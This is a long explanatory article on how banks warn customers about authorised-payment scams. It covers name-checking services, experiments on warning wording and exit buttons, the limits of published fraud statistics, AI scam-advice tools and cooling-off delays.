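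The growth in the total is equally hard to interpret. Customers took about 15 months to abandon the first A$100m in payments, according to NAB's *Customers abandon more than $100m in possible scam payments*, and then abandoned almost twice as much in the six months to March 2025. The highest monthly total in 2024 was A$26m, in December, so the six-month total implies an average of at least A$40m a month from January to March. NAB may have stopped many more scams in those months, but it may also have shown more alerts, or a few customers may have backed out of very large payments.

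### Finding out what the warning changed

A bank can separate these explanations with a comparison group. It shows the warning on a random half of the payments its software flags, then compares the outcomes of the two halves. Without the comparison group, the bank would credit the warning for every customer who would have stopped anyway.

Marketing researchers have a similar problem in working out whether an advertisement caused a sale. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) describes a standard division into people who act with or without the intervention, never act, act only because of it, or act only if left alone. Applied to scam victims, the useful group is those who stop only because of the warning. The last group would be victims who pay only because of the warning, which could happen when a scammer predicts the screen, as Mr C's caller did.

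Suppose a bank flags 20,000 payments and warns half of the customers. Each half contains 80 scams. Customers abandon 1,200 payments in the warned group and 400 in the other, so the warning stopped about 800 payments. Over the following months, 35 customers in the warned group report a scam, compared with 50 in the other. Reported scams are therefore 30% lower in the warned group, which is an estimate of *s*.

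This example assumes that about 38% of victims never report the fraud, as in the research cited by the Central Bank of Ireland. If victims in both groups are equally likely to report, the 30% estimate still holds, and the warning prevented about 24 scams instead of the 15 visible in the reports. The other 776 or so people stopped payments that weren't scams. However, victims who ignored a warning may report less often, because they are more embarrassed or expect the bank to refuse a refund. The warning would then look more effective than it was.

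A bank that doesn't want to leave flagged customers without a warning could add warnings at random to payments just below its usual threshold, so that nobody loses protection. It could also compare two designs, as researchers have done with targeted and general warnings. Some British firms told Frontier Economics that they test different designs for different scam types and amounts.

To learn more about payments that customers abandoned, the bank can check whether the customer paid the same person a week later, or whether the receiving account later turned out to belong to a criminal. It can also ask the customer what happened, though someone who still believes the scammer may sincerely call the payment legitimate.

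Legitimate payments that never happen are harder to detect, because no one reports them as fraud. Sales figures can reveal some of them. Open Banking, for example, lets customers pay shops directly from their bank accounts. One stakeholder told Frontier Economics that the share of customers who completed these payments fell by about 10 percentage points after one payment firm began asking people to use a card reader the first time they paid a merchant. Most of the lost payments were probably genuine purchases, although some customers may have paid by card instead.

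Scams that move to another bank are the hardest to find. The first bank sees an abandoned payment and receives no fraud report, just as it would if the warning had worked. To count these losses, it would need reports from the other bank, which might not arrive for years if the scam is a false investment.

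## Checking the payee's name

A bank can check the name of every new payee without a risk score, because the comparison takes moments and barely inconveniences an honest customer who typed the right name. The check is mainly useful against fraud for catching redirected payments.

### What happens after Joan types a name

Suppose Joan's builder is called Michael Byrne. She types his name and the account details from the invoice, and her bank sends them to the bank that holds the account. That bank compares the typed name with its record of the account holder and returns a result, which Joan sees before she authorises the payment.

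A few providers search a central database instead of asking the receiving bank, according to *IBAN-name check* (2023), a report by the consultancy Strategy& with the Austrian and German central banks and a bankers' association. If the receiving bank isn't connected, the Dutch provider SurePay uses past payments to estimate whether the name matches the account. The more often people have paid that account under that name, the more likely the two are to match. This is weaker evidence than the bank's own record, because a scammer who persuades several victims to pay one account under the same false name also creates a payment history.

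The comparison has to allow for small differences, or it would reject honest payees who go by a nickname such as "Mick". For euro payments into the bank's accounts, PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) counts differences in punctuation, word order and abbreviations such as "GmbH" as close matches. Other providers use different criteria.

| Result | Example | What Joan sees | What she can do |
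|---|---|---|---|
| Match | She types "Michael Byrne" and the account is his | Confirmation that the details match | Pay |
| Close match | She types "Micheal Byrne" | The correct name | Correct the name, or check with him first |
| No match | The account belongs to a stranger | A warning, usually without the stranger's name | Contact Michael, cancel, or pay anyway |
| Check unavailable | The receiving bank isn't connected, or the system fails | A notice that the bank couldn't check the name | Confirm the details another way, or pay unchecked |

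In the EU, unless the name check finds a match, the bank must warn the customer that the money may reach someone other than the intended payee, according to the Dutch Payments Association's *Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)*. Banks choose the wording. In every service that Strategy& reviewed, the customer could still make the payment.

Joan usually doesn't learn whose account it is. In Australia, for example, the bank hides the name on a personal account after a "no match" to protect the holder's privacy, though it may show the name on a business or government account (Australian Payments Plus, *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers*, 2026). If banks always showed the name, anyone with an account number could find out who owned it. But a scammer would find "this account belongs to Karen Holt" much harder to explain away than "the names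 do not match".

### A fact about this payment

Many victims ignore a general warning because they assume it is meant for someone else. A mismatch gives Joan a new fact about her own payment. It comes from the receiving bank's records, which the scammer can't edit, and the check works even if she lies to her bank about why she is paying. Mr C's false answers led his bank to show him the wrong warning, but the name check still correctly found a mismatch.

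The check also corrects a common mistake. *IBAN-Name Check* (Coeckelbergs, 2022) describes a Dutch study in which 22% of consumers were convinced that banks already compared the payee's name with the account, and another 60% assumed so. Before the check existed, the box for the payee's name probably gave many people a false sense of protection.

Customers seem to notice a mismatch. Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026) reports that they spend about three times as long on a "no match" as on a match. It also describes a bank customer in Newcastle, New South Wales, who was about to pay A$6,000 to a business that looked legitimate. The account details didn't match, so branch staff suggested checking the firm's registration number and insurance. The customer came back the next day and confirmed that it was a scam. The mismatch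 gave staff a specific reason to raise doubts, and the customer found the proof elsewhere.

### From Rabobank to the whole euro area

Rabobank introduced the first Dutch name check in September 2017, partly to catch mistakes. Dutch banks reissued the numbers of closed accounts after a few years, so a customer with an old address book could send money to a stranger.

British banks waited to introduce Confirmation of Payee until the PSR ordered them to. In August 2019 it gave that order to the six largest banking groups, which handled about 90% of transactions on Faster Payments and CHAPS, the system for high-value transfers. After a delay for the pandemic, most of their accounts had the check by July 2020. Smaller firms followed more slowly. In October 2024 Kate Fitzgerald, the regulator's head of policy, wrote that more than 300 firms had joined, covering over 99% of transactions, and that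 banks had run more than 2.5 billion checks since 2020.

Banks in the euro area have had to offer Verification of Payee since 9 October 2025. The British service checks a payee when the customer first adds the account or changes its details, while the European one runs before every transfer. Latvia's central bank, which runs one of the services, had processed 57.4 million requests by the end of February 2026, according to its *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*. In a survey that month, 68% of Latvians had noticed the check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. That is about a third of the population in under five months, far too many to be scams, so most of these people had probably mistyped something.

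Australia's service began in July 2025 and reached 150 million checks in its first year. One institution reported that customers had abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match". More than 10,000 of these were going to accounts listed on the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, through which banks share information about suspected crime. So fewer than 2 in 100 of the abandoned payments had a known link to crime. The rest may include unreported scams, but also payments that customers made to the same person after correcting the name.

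### Mistakes fell

The best evidence for the name check concerns people who accidentally send money to the wrong account. The Payment Systems Regulator's consultation paper *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) reports, using quarterly data from the six banking groups, that misdirected payments began to fall as a share of all payments in early 2020, when the first banks introduced the check. The share fell further as more banks joined, then levelled off at the end of the year. Strategy& cites later figures from the regulator that put the fall at 35% in the first year.

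Dutch figures are larger. Rabobank said transfers to wrong accounts had halved and that the check prevented about 1,500 a day, according to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens. SurePay, which began as a Rabobank venture, claims a 67% reduction. None of these figures comes from a trial with a comparison group, and the Dutch ones come from businesses with an interest in the result. But they all indicate a reduction, and the British fall followed the banks' own timetable.

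Public bodies benefit too. The Scottish Government's *ScotPayments Confirmation of Payee* (2025) reports that about 10% of the government's checks in 2025 came back as "no match", and that in 12% of those the account didn't exist. Correcting these details before payment saved about 60 hours of staff time.

Typing errors don't adapt to the check. Scammers do, and so the evidence on scams is much less clear.

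### How scams get past the check

The simplest way to get past the check is to run a scam in which the payee's name matches the account. A sham investment firm can use an account in its own name, and a romance scammer can ask for money under the name of whoever owns the mule account. Some investment scammers have the victim first send the money to another account in her own name, such as one at a cryptocurrency exchange, and then move it on. The PSR left romance and investment scams out of its analysis because the check was unlikely to affect them.

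Scammers who impersonate a bank can explain away a name mismatch. British banks told the regulator that callers often claimed to have opened a "safe account" for the victim that was too new to produce a match. If the victim accepts this once, the British system doesn't check the name again for later payments to the same account, and these scams often involve several payments. The European service would repeat the warning each time, though the victim may have stopped reading it by the third payment.

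A scammer can also tell the victim to enter the mule's real name. British banks reported that criminals did this and then used the match as proof that the payment was genuine. The check does harm in this case, because a customer with doubts has seen her own bank confirm the details. A match means only that the name belongs to the account, but customers can easily take it to mean that the payment is safe, especially if the app shows a green tick.

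Scammers can also use accounts that the check doesn't cover. In 2021 British banks could not run it in about 10–15% of cases, because the receiving firm either hadn't joined or used a different way to identify its customers. Most of those gaps have since closed within Britain, but scammers can still use accounts abroad. One Dutch bank told Strategy& that invoice fraud within the Netherlands had fallen significantly and that fraudulent payments had moved abroad.

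### Most mismatches are innocent

Customers learn from ordinary payments, without a scammer telling them, that a mismatch is usually harmless. Strategy& collected estimates from several providers. At one, about 66% of checks were full matches, so about a third found some discrepancy. At others, 90% or more were full matches. Joint accounts, nicknames and trading names all cause discrepancies.

The example in the previous section had 90 scams among 100,000 payments to new payees. About 11% of British scam cases in 2025 were redirection scams, which would be about 10 of the 90. If 5% of checks return "no match", customers see 5,000 mismatches, and at most 1 in 500 of these is a redirection scam. Even if all 90 scams produced a mismatch, only 1 in 56 mismatches would be a scam. Customers who carry on after a "no match" are nearly always right to, so they learn to ignore the warning, even when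 the payment is a scam.

Looser matching would reduce these false alarms but let more wrong accounts through as close matches. Coeckelbergs argues that British banks match too strictly because they are liable if the check wrongly reports a match, and that British customers therefore dismiss the result more often. The comparison needs better evidence, because the article prefers the Dutch approach, which SurePay pioneered, and is based on an event in which SurePay was a partner.

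Wording adds to the problem. In the Payment Systems Regulator's response paper *Confirmation of Payee* (October 2021), firms and consumer groups said customers didn't always know the difference between "no match", "partial match" and "not available", which call for different reactions. A partial match may need only a corrected spelling, and "not available" is no evidence either way. Some respondents also blamed "click fatigue", meaning customers tap through the result because it is one of many screens. They hadn't tested this, but it fits the research on habituation.

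Banks can still use a mismatch after the customer has dismissed it. SurePay's chief executive told Coeckelbergs that banks had begun to feed mismatches into the software that monitors payments. Several €10,000 transfers in a row, each with a "no match", could then trigger a stronger response. Mismatches can also help the receiving bank, because if many people try to pay one of its accounts under different names, the account may belong to a mule.

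### Where the 81% comes from

Supporters of the name check often cite an 81% fall in fraud in the Netherlands. Strategy& quotes the European Parliament as saying that "the number of fraudulent domestic transfers has dropped by 81%". But the Parliament hadn't studied the matter. The sentence comes from a written question that one of its members, Manders, sent to the European Commission, as Vixio's *PSD3 Watch* reported.

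The figure appears to come from SurePay. Coeckelbergs's article, published in January 2022 after an event with the company's chief executive, says more narrowly that SurePay eliminated 81% of cases in which the concern was whether the payee was the right one. That covers changed invoices and similar redirection, but not investment or purchase scams. At the same event, the head of the Dutch payments association said that victims of "safe account" calls sometimes ignored the red flag in their panic. The article doesn't give the dates SurePay compared, the number of cases or how it counted them.

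Others have broadened the claim when repeating it. Manders applied it to all fraudulent domestic transfers, and Signicat, which resells SurePay's product, says the product cut "bank and identity fraud by 81%".

An 81% fall in redirection would be valuable, but it would reduce total scam losses by much less. If redirection caused a quarter of all scam losses, the total would fall by about a fifth, provided that scammers didn't switch to other kinds of scam. They seem to have done so. Total losses to payment fraud in the Netherlands rose in 2021, with a steep increase in scams that trick people into making a transfer, according to Vixio's *Fraud Spike In The Netherlands* (2022). Most Dutch banks had offered the name check for years by then. The 81% fall and the rise in total losses could both be correct, because the first covers only redirection and the second covers all payment fraud.

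### What the British figures can't show

British figures have been exaggerated in similar ways. *IBAN Name Check*, by the consultancy Projective Group, credits the first year of Confirmation of Payee with a 15–20% reduction in APP scams, citing UK Finance. But in the UK Finance figures that the PSR quotes for 2020, the number of scam payments rose by 40% and losses rose by 5%. For redirection scams alone, the number of payments rose by 62% while losses fell by 9%, mainly because there were fewer invoice scams, which tend to hit businesses. Total losses then rose by about 39% in 2021, according to Strategy&.

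These increases don't prove that the check failed, either. The pandemic pushed more people into online payments and left many of them isolated. Banks introduced the check at different times, so no single date separates the periods before and after it. They also never checked payees that customers had added earlier. The PSR concluded that redirection scams would probably have grown even more without the check, but it couldn't estimate by how much.

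It did find that between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, redirection scams paid into banks with the check fell, while those paid into firms without it rose. Strategy& puts the fall at more than 10% and the rise at more than 60%, and presents them as evidence that the check reduced fraud. But the figures show where the stolen money arrived. Suppose banks with the check receive 100 scam payments a month and firms without it receive 50. If scammers move 10 payments from the first group to the second, scams fall by 10% at the banks with the check and rise by 20% at the firms without it, and every victim still loses the money. The move suggests that scammers found the check inconvenient, but it can't show how many people the check saved.

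Strategy&'s paper also reports that more than 25% of relevant scam attempts "still succeeded" after a "no match". But the PSR's data covered only completed scams, so the figure means that more than a quarter of *successful* scams had produced a "no match" first. Without knowing how many people saw a "no match" and stopped, we can't tell how often scams succeeded after one. If 25 victims carried on and another 25 people stopped, the success rate would be 50%, but it would be only 5% if 475 people stopped.

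By October 2021 the regulator had seen a continuing fall in scams that went ahead after a "no match", and suggested that more customers were heeding the result. That may be true, but the regulator also had evidence that scammers were switching to mule names that matched and to firms without the check. Both changes would also reduce the number.

The more recent fall in British scam losses is no better as a test of the name check. Frontier Economics compared the first year of the reimbursement requirement with 2023, when the six largest banking groups had already had the check for about three years, so the baseline already included any benefit to their customers. Smaller firms were still adding the check until October 2024, when the reimbursement requirement began, so wider coverage may have contributed to the fall that followed. Frontier Economics was evaluating reimbursement and didn't try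 to separate the two effects. It also couldn't control statistically for other influences on fraud, because the new rule applied to every firm at once.

A bank could measure the effect more directly by varying what its customers see after a mismatch. For instance, if privacy law allowed it, the bank could show the account holder's name to some customers and not to others. Counting scams before and after a national launch won't establish the effect, even with many years of data.

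### Alerts about reported accounts

Hong Kong's banks use a different check, comparing the receiving account with Scameter, a police database of scam reports. They show a "High Risk" alert if someone has linked the account to a scam, and the customer can then cancel or proceed. The Hong Kong Information Services Department's advertisement *Be aware of the High Risk Alert. Be vigilant when you pay* shows people about to pay for a pop star's autograph, discounted goods and an investment that the star supposedly recommends.

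A name check could miss all three, since the account may well be in the name the seller gave. A scam report is evidence about what the account holder has done, so it can expose a false purpose as well as a wrong payee. It is also harder for the scammer to explain away. A scammer can plausibly blame a failed name check on the account being too new, but there are few innocent explanations for an account that other people have reported for fraud.

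A name mismatch can protect the first person a scammer sends to a mule account, but an alert depends on an earlier report. For a false investment, that report may come years too late. Criminals who change accounts often enough will avoid the alerts. Reports can also be mistaken or malicious, so an honest trader in a dispute with a customer might have their account flagged.

The two checks work well together because each can catch fraud that the other misses. For example, both flagged the roughly 10,000 abandoned payments to listed accounts in Australia. A bank that sees both warnings has good reason to do more than show another screen. When neither appears, the customer has learned very little. The Hong Kong advertisement ends with a reminder that the absence of an alert doesn't guarantee a payment is safe, and the same is true of a matching name.

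## What makes a payment warning work

A failed name check or a police report gives the customer a specific reason to stop. Often the bank has only a high risk score, so the warning's effect depends heavily on its wording, its timing and the buttons on the screen. Researchers have compared warnings in a simulated banking app and in a live payment service, and in both, the most effective warnings also put people off legitimate payments.

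### Eight versions of one banking app

In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) asked British adults to make or cancel each of three payments in a simulated banking app. The payments were for a new kitchen, a laptop advertised on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue bill from HMRC, the tax authority. One of the three, chosen at random for each participant, was a scam. Participants could look at the email, advert or invoice behind each request, and the fraudulent documents contained clues such as awkward wording or a sender's address that didn't fit.

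Participants earned half the value of each legitimate payment they made and lost the full value of a scam payment. Cancelling a scam cost nothing, but cancelling a legitimate payment lost them money. In the tax task, the bill was £1,345.90 and failing to pay a real one could cost £5,000, according to Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021), an early report on the same experiment. Someone who cared only about earnings should have paid unless they were at least 81% sure that the bill was false. The real sums were small, though, because £1,000 in the survey was worth £1.

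The control version closely followed Santander's real app, with its usual warnings. The other versions added one or more of three features:

- **Targeting.** The app asked extra questions about the payment and showed warnings mainly when it classed the payment as risky.
- **Loss-based wording.** The text pointed out how much money the participant could lose, and also appealed to social norms.
- **Exit options.** Visible buttons let the participant cancel, save the payment for later or call the bank. The researchers use the marketing term "calls to action".

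There are eight versions, one for each combination of these features. The table shows how many participants paid the scam and what share of the legitimate payments they made.

| Version of the app | Paid the scam | Legitimate payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 22% | 57% |
| Loss-based wording | 18% | 51% |
| Exit options | 10% | 43% |
| Loss-based wording and exit options | 8% | 37% |
| Targeting | 23% | 65% |
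| Targeting and loss-based wording | 22% | 67% |
| Targeting and exit options | 4% | 50% |
| All three | 6% | 49% |

Targeted warnings with exit options worked best against scams, cutting the share of participants who paid one from 22% to 4%. Loss-based wording alone cut it to 18%. Targeting alone did not significantly reduce that share, but participants made more legitimate payments, probably because the app no longer showed them needless warnings.

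The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests that measures should, where possible, reduce fraudulent payments while maintaining or increasing legitimate ones. None of the seven new versions did both. Those that significantly reduced scam payments also reduced legitimate ones, and those that increased legitimate payments had little effect on scam payments.

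The best version reduced the share of legitimate payments made by only 7 percentage points, but a third of the payments in the experiment were scams. For every 300 payments, it would stop about 18 scams and lose 14 legitimate payments. If a bank showed it on alerts where only 1 in 14 payments was a scam, the same effects would mean losing about 90 legitimate payments to stop 18 scams. The real loss is probably smaller, because the experiment counted only payments made during the survey, and a customer who saves a payment for later can make it the next day.

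### Why a way out may do more than a reason

Akesson and colleagues suggest that information about fraud may not be enough, and that people also need a reminder that they can stop and an easy way to do it. Payment screens usually lead customers towards one large button. A customer with a vague doubt has to work out how to leave, and may feel she needs a good reason to. A button marked "save for later" lets her stop without deciding whether the seller is a criminal or telling him she doesn't trust him.

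In a survey for CommBank's *Why scams still succeed* (2026), 30% of scam victims had suspected a scam and gone ahead anyway. A way to back out of the payment lets these people act on their suspicion, which another warning would only repeat.

Participants' answers fit this explanation. In the control group, 83% agreed that it was easy to cancel a payment. That rose to 90% with exit options and 92% with exit options and targeting, but fell to 79% with targeting alone. Participants who saw targeted, loss-based warnings without the new buttons paid the laptop scam more often than the control group (41% against 33%). The extra questions may have made the process harder to leave, which would help explain why targeting alone did so little against scams.

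Closer reading of the warnings is a less likely explanation. In the control group, 89% said they had read them, and the share was only two to four points higher in the other groups. People may overstate how much they read, but reported reading didn't stand out in the groups whose warnings had exit options. The experiment can't show whether the buttons made people think for longer, because response times varied too much for a useful comparison.

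Open Banking offers another explanation for the weak effect of targeting: the warnings may not have been convincing enough. If so, a better reason to stop might have worked without a better way to stop. A prominent "cancel" button may also act as a warning, since participants could take it as a hint that something was wrong. And because the three buttons appeared together, nobody knows whether cancelling, postponing or calling the bank accounted for most of the effect.

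Exit options kept their effect over the three tasks better than loss-based wording did. When the scam came first, loss-based wording reduced the share of participants who paid from 27% to 19%. When it came third, the share was 18% with or without the wording. Targeted warnings with exit options cut scam payments from 27% to 5% in the first task and from 18% to 1% in the third. Participants may have got used to a message about losing money, whereas a button is still useful to someone who has stopped reading the text around it.

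### What the simulation left out

Participants knew from the instructions that some payments might not be legitimate. Real customers get no such notice, and most aren't looking for fraud when they pay a builder. Akesson and colleagues think the notice made participants more suspicious and probably exaggerated the loss of legitimate payments. Even in the control group, participants made only 57% of the legitimate payments, far too few for a real bank.

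The targeting was also much more accurate than a bank's. For half of the participants with targeted warnings, the app never misclassified a payment, so every risk warning they saw was for a scam. The other half also got some false alarms, and they made about 3 percentage points fewer legitimate payments but were no more likely to pay the scam. But a few false alarms in one sitting are very different from a year in which nearly every warning is wrong, so the experiment can't show how long targeted warnings would keep working.

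Many people also dropped out, and only 8,958 of the 15,888 adults recruited completed all three tasks. Each version kept 1,105 to 1,147 people of similar ages and incomes, so the dropout rate doesn't seem to have differed much between versions, and comparing them is fairly safe. But those who stayed spent an average of seven minutes on each payment and may be more patient than customers who tap past a warning in seconds.

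The study's most serious limitation is that it left out the scammer. Nobody phoned the participants, told them which button to press or spent three months faking a romance with them. Mr C's caller could easily have explained away a "save for later" button. The results are most relevant to purchase and invoice scams, where the victim may be alone with the app when she pays, and much less relevant to scams in which someone is coaching her.

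### New warnings on Alipay

A field test avoids many of these problems, because customers are making their own payments and the scammers are real. Wen and colleagues ran one on Alipay for two months. When the platform's software flagged possible fraud, about 4 million users saw the existing warning, 43,015 randomly chosen users saw one new warning and 153,470 saw another.

Privacy rules and false alarms limited what the new warnings could say. Telling users that the receiving account was new or showed abnormal activity might have been the most persuasive warning, but the team couldn't do that and relied on wording instead.

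| Warning | Main wording | Fraud cases per 10,000 warnings | Legitimate payments that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | "Beware of Fraud", a list of common scams, and advice to cancel if it is a fraud | 24 | 94.6% |
| "Highly likely" | This transaction is "highly likely to be deceptive"; scammers may use a fake identity; the money is difficult to recover | 13 | 90.4% |
| "May be scammed" | "You may be scammed"; beware of repeated tasks or requests to buy virtual goods; orders made outside an official platform can't be refunded; verify the order first | 17 | 90.9% |

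The paper gives the fraud rates as 0.24, 0.13 and 0.17 without a unit. The table lists them as percentages because that reading fits the paper's test statistics for the differences. If the rates were fractions, those statistics would be more than a hundred times larger, and the existing warning would have preceded nearly a million frauds in two months.

The paper's stated improvements don't match its rates. It reports a 62.3% fall for the "highly likely" warning and a 45.8% fall for the "may be scammed" warning, and its conclusion gives their average, 54.05%. But the rate fell from 24 to 13 with the "highly likely" warning, a fall of 45.8%, and from 24 to 17 with the "may be scammed" warning, a fall of about 29%. The researchers may have attached the 45.8% figure to the wrong warning.

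The corrected improvements are still large for a change of wording, but they rest on fairly small numbers of fraud cases. The "highly likely" group had about 56 cases, compared with the roughly 103 expected under the old warning. The difference between the two new warnings is close to what chance could produce, so the test doesn't establish which is better.

Both new warnings begin by telling the user that this payment, or this person, may be involved in a scam, while the old one begins with general advice. This difference fits the interviews, in which victims said they had taken warnings for general notices. The "may be scammed" warning also describes what some victims are doing when they see it, so the student whose supposed job was buying goods for an online shop might recognise her own task in it.

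But the new warnings also had different icons and described the consequences differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single phrase. Some Alipay users had probably seen the old warning many times, so part of the improvement may have come from novelty and would fade.

The "highly likely" warning was also untrue for nearly everyone who saw it. About 95% of the payments in the comparison group were apparently legitimate and went ahead, so at most about 1 in 20 flagged payments could have been a reported or prevented scam. A bank that tells honest customers their payments are probably fraudulent may get their attention for two months and then lose it. "You may be scammed" is accurate, and the test provides little evidence that the exaggerated warning worked better.

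For every 10,000 warnings, the "highly likely" version prevented about 11 more frauds than the old one, and about 420 fewer legitimate payments went ahead, or roughly 38 for each fraud prevented. For the "may be scammed" version, the figure was about 53. The researchers considered a pass rate above 90% commercially acceptable. Whether the change was worth it depends on how much each fraud would have cost and how many of the honest users paid later, which the paper doesn't report.

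### More caution or better judgement

A warning can reduce fraud by making people more cautious, so that they refuse more payments of every kind, or by improving their *discrimination*, the ability to tell scams from legitimate requests. Someone who refuses every payment avoids losing money to scammers, but she hasn't learned to recognise a scam, and she also leaves legitimate bills unpaid, such as her builder's.

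Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, separated the two in an online experiment with 1,000 people in Kenya. Participants read 12 text messages, of which eight were scams and four were genuine messages from organisations such as banks and phone companies. After the first six, a random half spent about a minute reading common advice on spotting scams, which told them to look for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for PINs or passwords.

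Without the tips, participants correctly identified 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages in the second set. The tips raised accuracy on scams by 8 percentage points but lowered it on genuine messages by 9, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Paying participants for correct answers made little difference to this pattern, so lack of effort probably didn't cause it.

Even the small overall gain depended on the high share of scams, which made up two-thirds of the messages. If only 5 of every 100 messages were scams, and people judged scams and genuine messages as accurately as before, those without the tips would judge about 71 correctly and those with the tips about 63. The tips would help people catch one more scam for roughly every 21 additional genuine messages they wrongly distrusted. That could be worthwhile if the genuine messages were advertisements, but less so if they were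 fraud alerts from the bank.

The genuine messages were part of the problem. Two of the four contained a feature that the tips warned about, such as a shortened link. The tips made participants more likely to reject those two, but not the other two. Banks could reduce the harm from their own advice by not sending messages that look like scams. The evidence is thin, since it comes from four messages, but the change would cost banks very little.

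Participants also became more confident after reading the tips, though their overall judgement barely improved. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise in confidence after fraud lessons for 780 people from small businesses in Nigeria. The most intensive lesson lasted 25 minutes and included worked examples. Participants then judged 20 invented messages and calls. They knew more about fraud four weeks later, but the lessons didn't significantly improve how well they recognised scams or genuine contacts. The estimated effects were larger for longer lessons, so a small benefit is possible. Customers who feel sure they can spot a scam may be quicker to dismiss a warning about one.

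In the banking-app experiment, older participants were more cautious than younger ones, but their judgement was not much better. Compared with participants aged 18 to 24, those aged 65 and over were 3 percentage points less likely to pay the scam, but 23 points less likely to make a legitimate payment. A bank that looked only at scams would conclude that older customers had slightly better judgement, and would overlook the legitimate payments they turned down.

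Exit options also made people more cautious. On their own, they stopped about a quarter of the legitimate payments and more than half of the scam payments. If participants had used the new buttons at random, both kinds of payment would have fallen by the same proportion, so the difference suggests that the buttons helped people act on suspicions they already had.

With targeting added, the app stopped about four-fifths of the scam payments and an eighth of the legitimate ones. Much of the improvement in telling them apart came from the software, which had information identifying the scam payment. A real bank's software has far less information, so customers would have to judge more for themselves.

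### Specific tips and advice from AI

The Alipay test changed too many things at once to show whether a warning about a particular scam works better than general advice. A trial by the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin could answer that. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci et al., 2025) describes the plan, in which 3,000 people use a simulated banking app and, just before confirming a payment, see general tips, tips about the type of scam in question, a visual warning or nothing extra.

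The trial's main measures cover scam and legitimate payments separately. It also counts the people who get every decision right, which no one can do by trusting or suspecting every payment. With 750 people in each group, it should detect a change of about 3.5 percentage points, slightly less than the effect of loss-based wording in the British experiment. The researchers planned to finish in May 2025, but they have not posted any results on the trial registry.

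*Caught in the Net* (Us-Salam, Jose and Kelly, 2026), a separate survey of nearly 3,000 Irish adults, gives some indirect support to specific advice. Knowledge about fraud predicted fewer experiences of it, while general financial knowledge did not. But people who know a lot about fraud may also be more careful in other ways, so teaching the same facts to other customers might not protect them equally well.

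AI could make specific advice much easier to provide, because a language model can respond to the actual advert or conversation. Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK-first AI tool to combat scams* (2025) announced a tool that does this for purchase scams. Customers upload pictures of an item and its advert from an online marketplace, and the tool checks for signs of fraud and gives advice within seconds.

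Starling Bank says the tool increased the cancellation rate for marketplace payments by 300%, which makes it four times as high. The bank doesn't give the starting rate or say how many of the cancelled purchases were scams. Customers who upload an advert may already be suspicious, and some would have cancelled without the tool. Those who trust the seller completely are unlikely to open it.

Researchers have also tried AI warnings that appear unprompted. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tests alerts from a language model during a simulated phone scam, with comparison groups that see a single alert or none. Participants watch a video of a call from a supposed prosecutor and report whether they think it is a scam. Watching someone else's call is much less stressful than being accused of a crime, and saying that a call is a scam is easier than hanging up. Because the simulated call is a scam, the experiment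 also can't show whether the alerts would make people distrust a real prosecutor.

*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) tries a different kind of explanation, using software that predicts what a scammer might write next to show the user where the conversation is heading. In a survey with four scam conversations and four harmless ones, participants compared a scam score alone with a score plus a predicted reply, and rated how helpful the reply was. But the predicted replies looked like scam messages even in the harmless conversations, and participants had to be told this.

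A user who missed that note might see an invented request for money beside a friend's message and start to distrust the friend. An AI system can write a specific and convincing reason for suspicion even when a payment is legitimate, so a test of AI-written warnings needs to include plenty of legitimate payments. It also needs to record whether people go ahead and pay, since they may find an explanation helpful and still do so.

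### A better warning for Joan

Suppose Joan tells her bank she is paying an invoice, and the bank's software flags her £4,000 payment to the builder. The bank could show her a warning like this: "This invoice may be a scam. Criminals change the account number on real invoices. Call your builder on a number you had before you got this invoice." Buttons below it would let her save the payment while she checks, cancel it, call the bank or pay now.

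The opening is direct and is about this specific payment, like the better warnings on Alipay. It uses "may" because most flagged invoices are genuine. The description of the scam could help Joan recognise her own situation, but only if the bank has identified the right scam, which it hadn't in Mr C's case.

The advice to call the builder gives Joan a way to settle the question. In the CommBank research, 87% of victims hadn't made an independent check before they realised they had been scammed, and many said they hadn't thought it necessary or didn't know how or where to check. In the same research, 3,157 Australians judged mock investment adverts correctly only 62% of the time. Many customers can't reliably identify a scam by looking harder at what the scammer sent them. But nobody has separately tested the part of a warning that advises an independent check, so the case for it is mostly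 common sense.

The bank should probably show the warning together with the result of the name check. In a second experiment, Open Banking studied payments that start in one app and finish in the customer's banking app. When the name check and the scam warning both appeared in the banking app, 20% of participants paid the scam. When both appeared in the first app, 21% did. When the name check appeared in the first app and the warning in the banking app, 26% did, perhaps because participants found it harder to connect the two pieces of evidence. These were early results from about 1,500 people, half the planned number, and they don't show whether a warning works better at the start of a payment or just before the end.

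Targeting matters mainly because of Joan's legitimate payments. If a screen like this appeared on every gas bill, she might get used to it, and she might sometimes put off a bill she should have paid. In the simulated app, participants with exit options made 43% of the legitimate payments in the untargeted version and 50% in the targeted one. The targeted version also stopped more scams, so here the bank doesn't have to choose between protecting customers and leaving them alone.

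The buttons have the strongest experimental support of anything on the screen, but that support comes only from a simulation. A bank could test each button separately on real customers by adding it to a random half of its warnings. "Save for later" might provide most of the benefit with the least inconvenience, because Joan could call the builder in the morning and pay him with two taps if the invoice was genuine.

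A customer like Mr A, who thought he was helping to catch a criminal inside the bank, could easily have ignored all of these buttons because he didn't want a way out. The bank would have needed a measure he couldn't dismiss.

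## Delays and cooling-off periods

A customer usually can't skip a delay, but the delay alone doesn't protect her. The Co-operative Bank held both of Mr A's payments, and he still sent the money. A delay works only if something changes before it ends, such as what the customer believes or what the bank knows.

### Who starts the wait and who can end it

A *cooling-off period* is a fixed wait that applies to everyone in a given situation, such as having just added a new payee, whereas a hold applies to one suspicious payment. Customers can also postpone a payment themselves, for instance with a "save for later" button.

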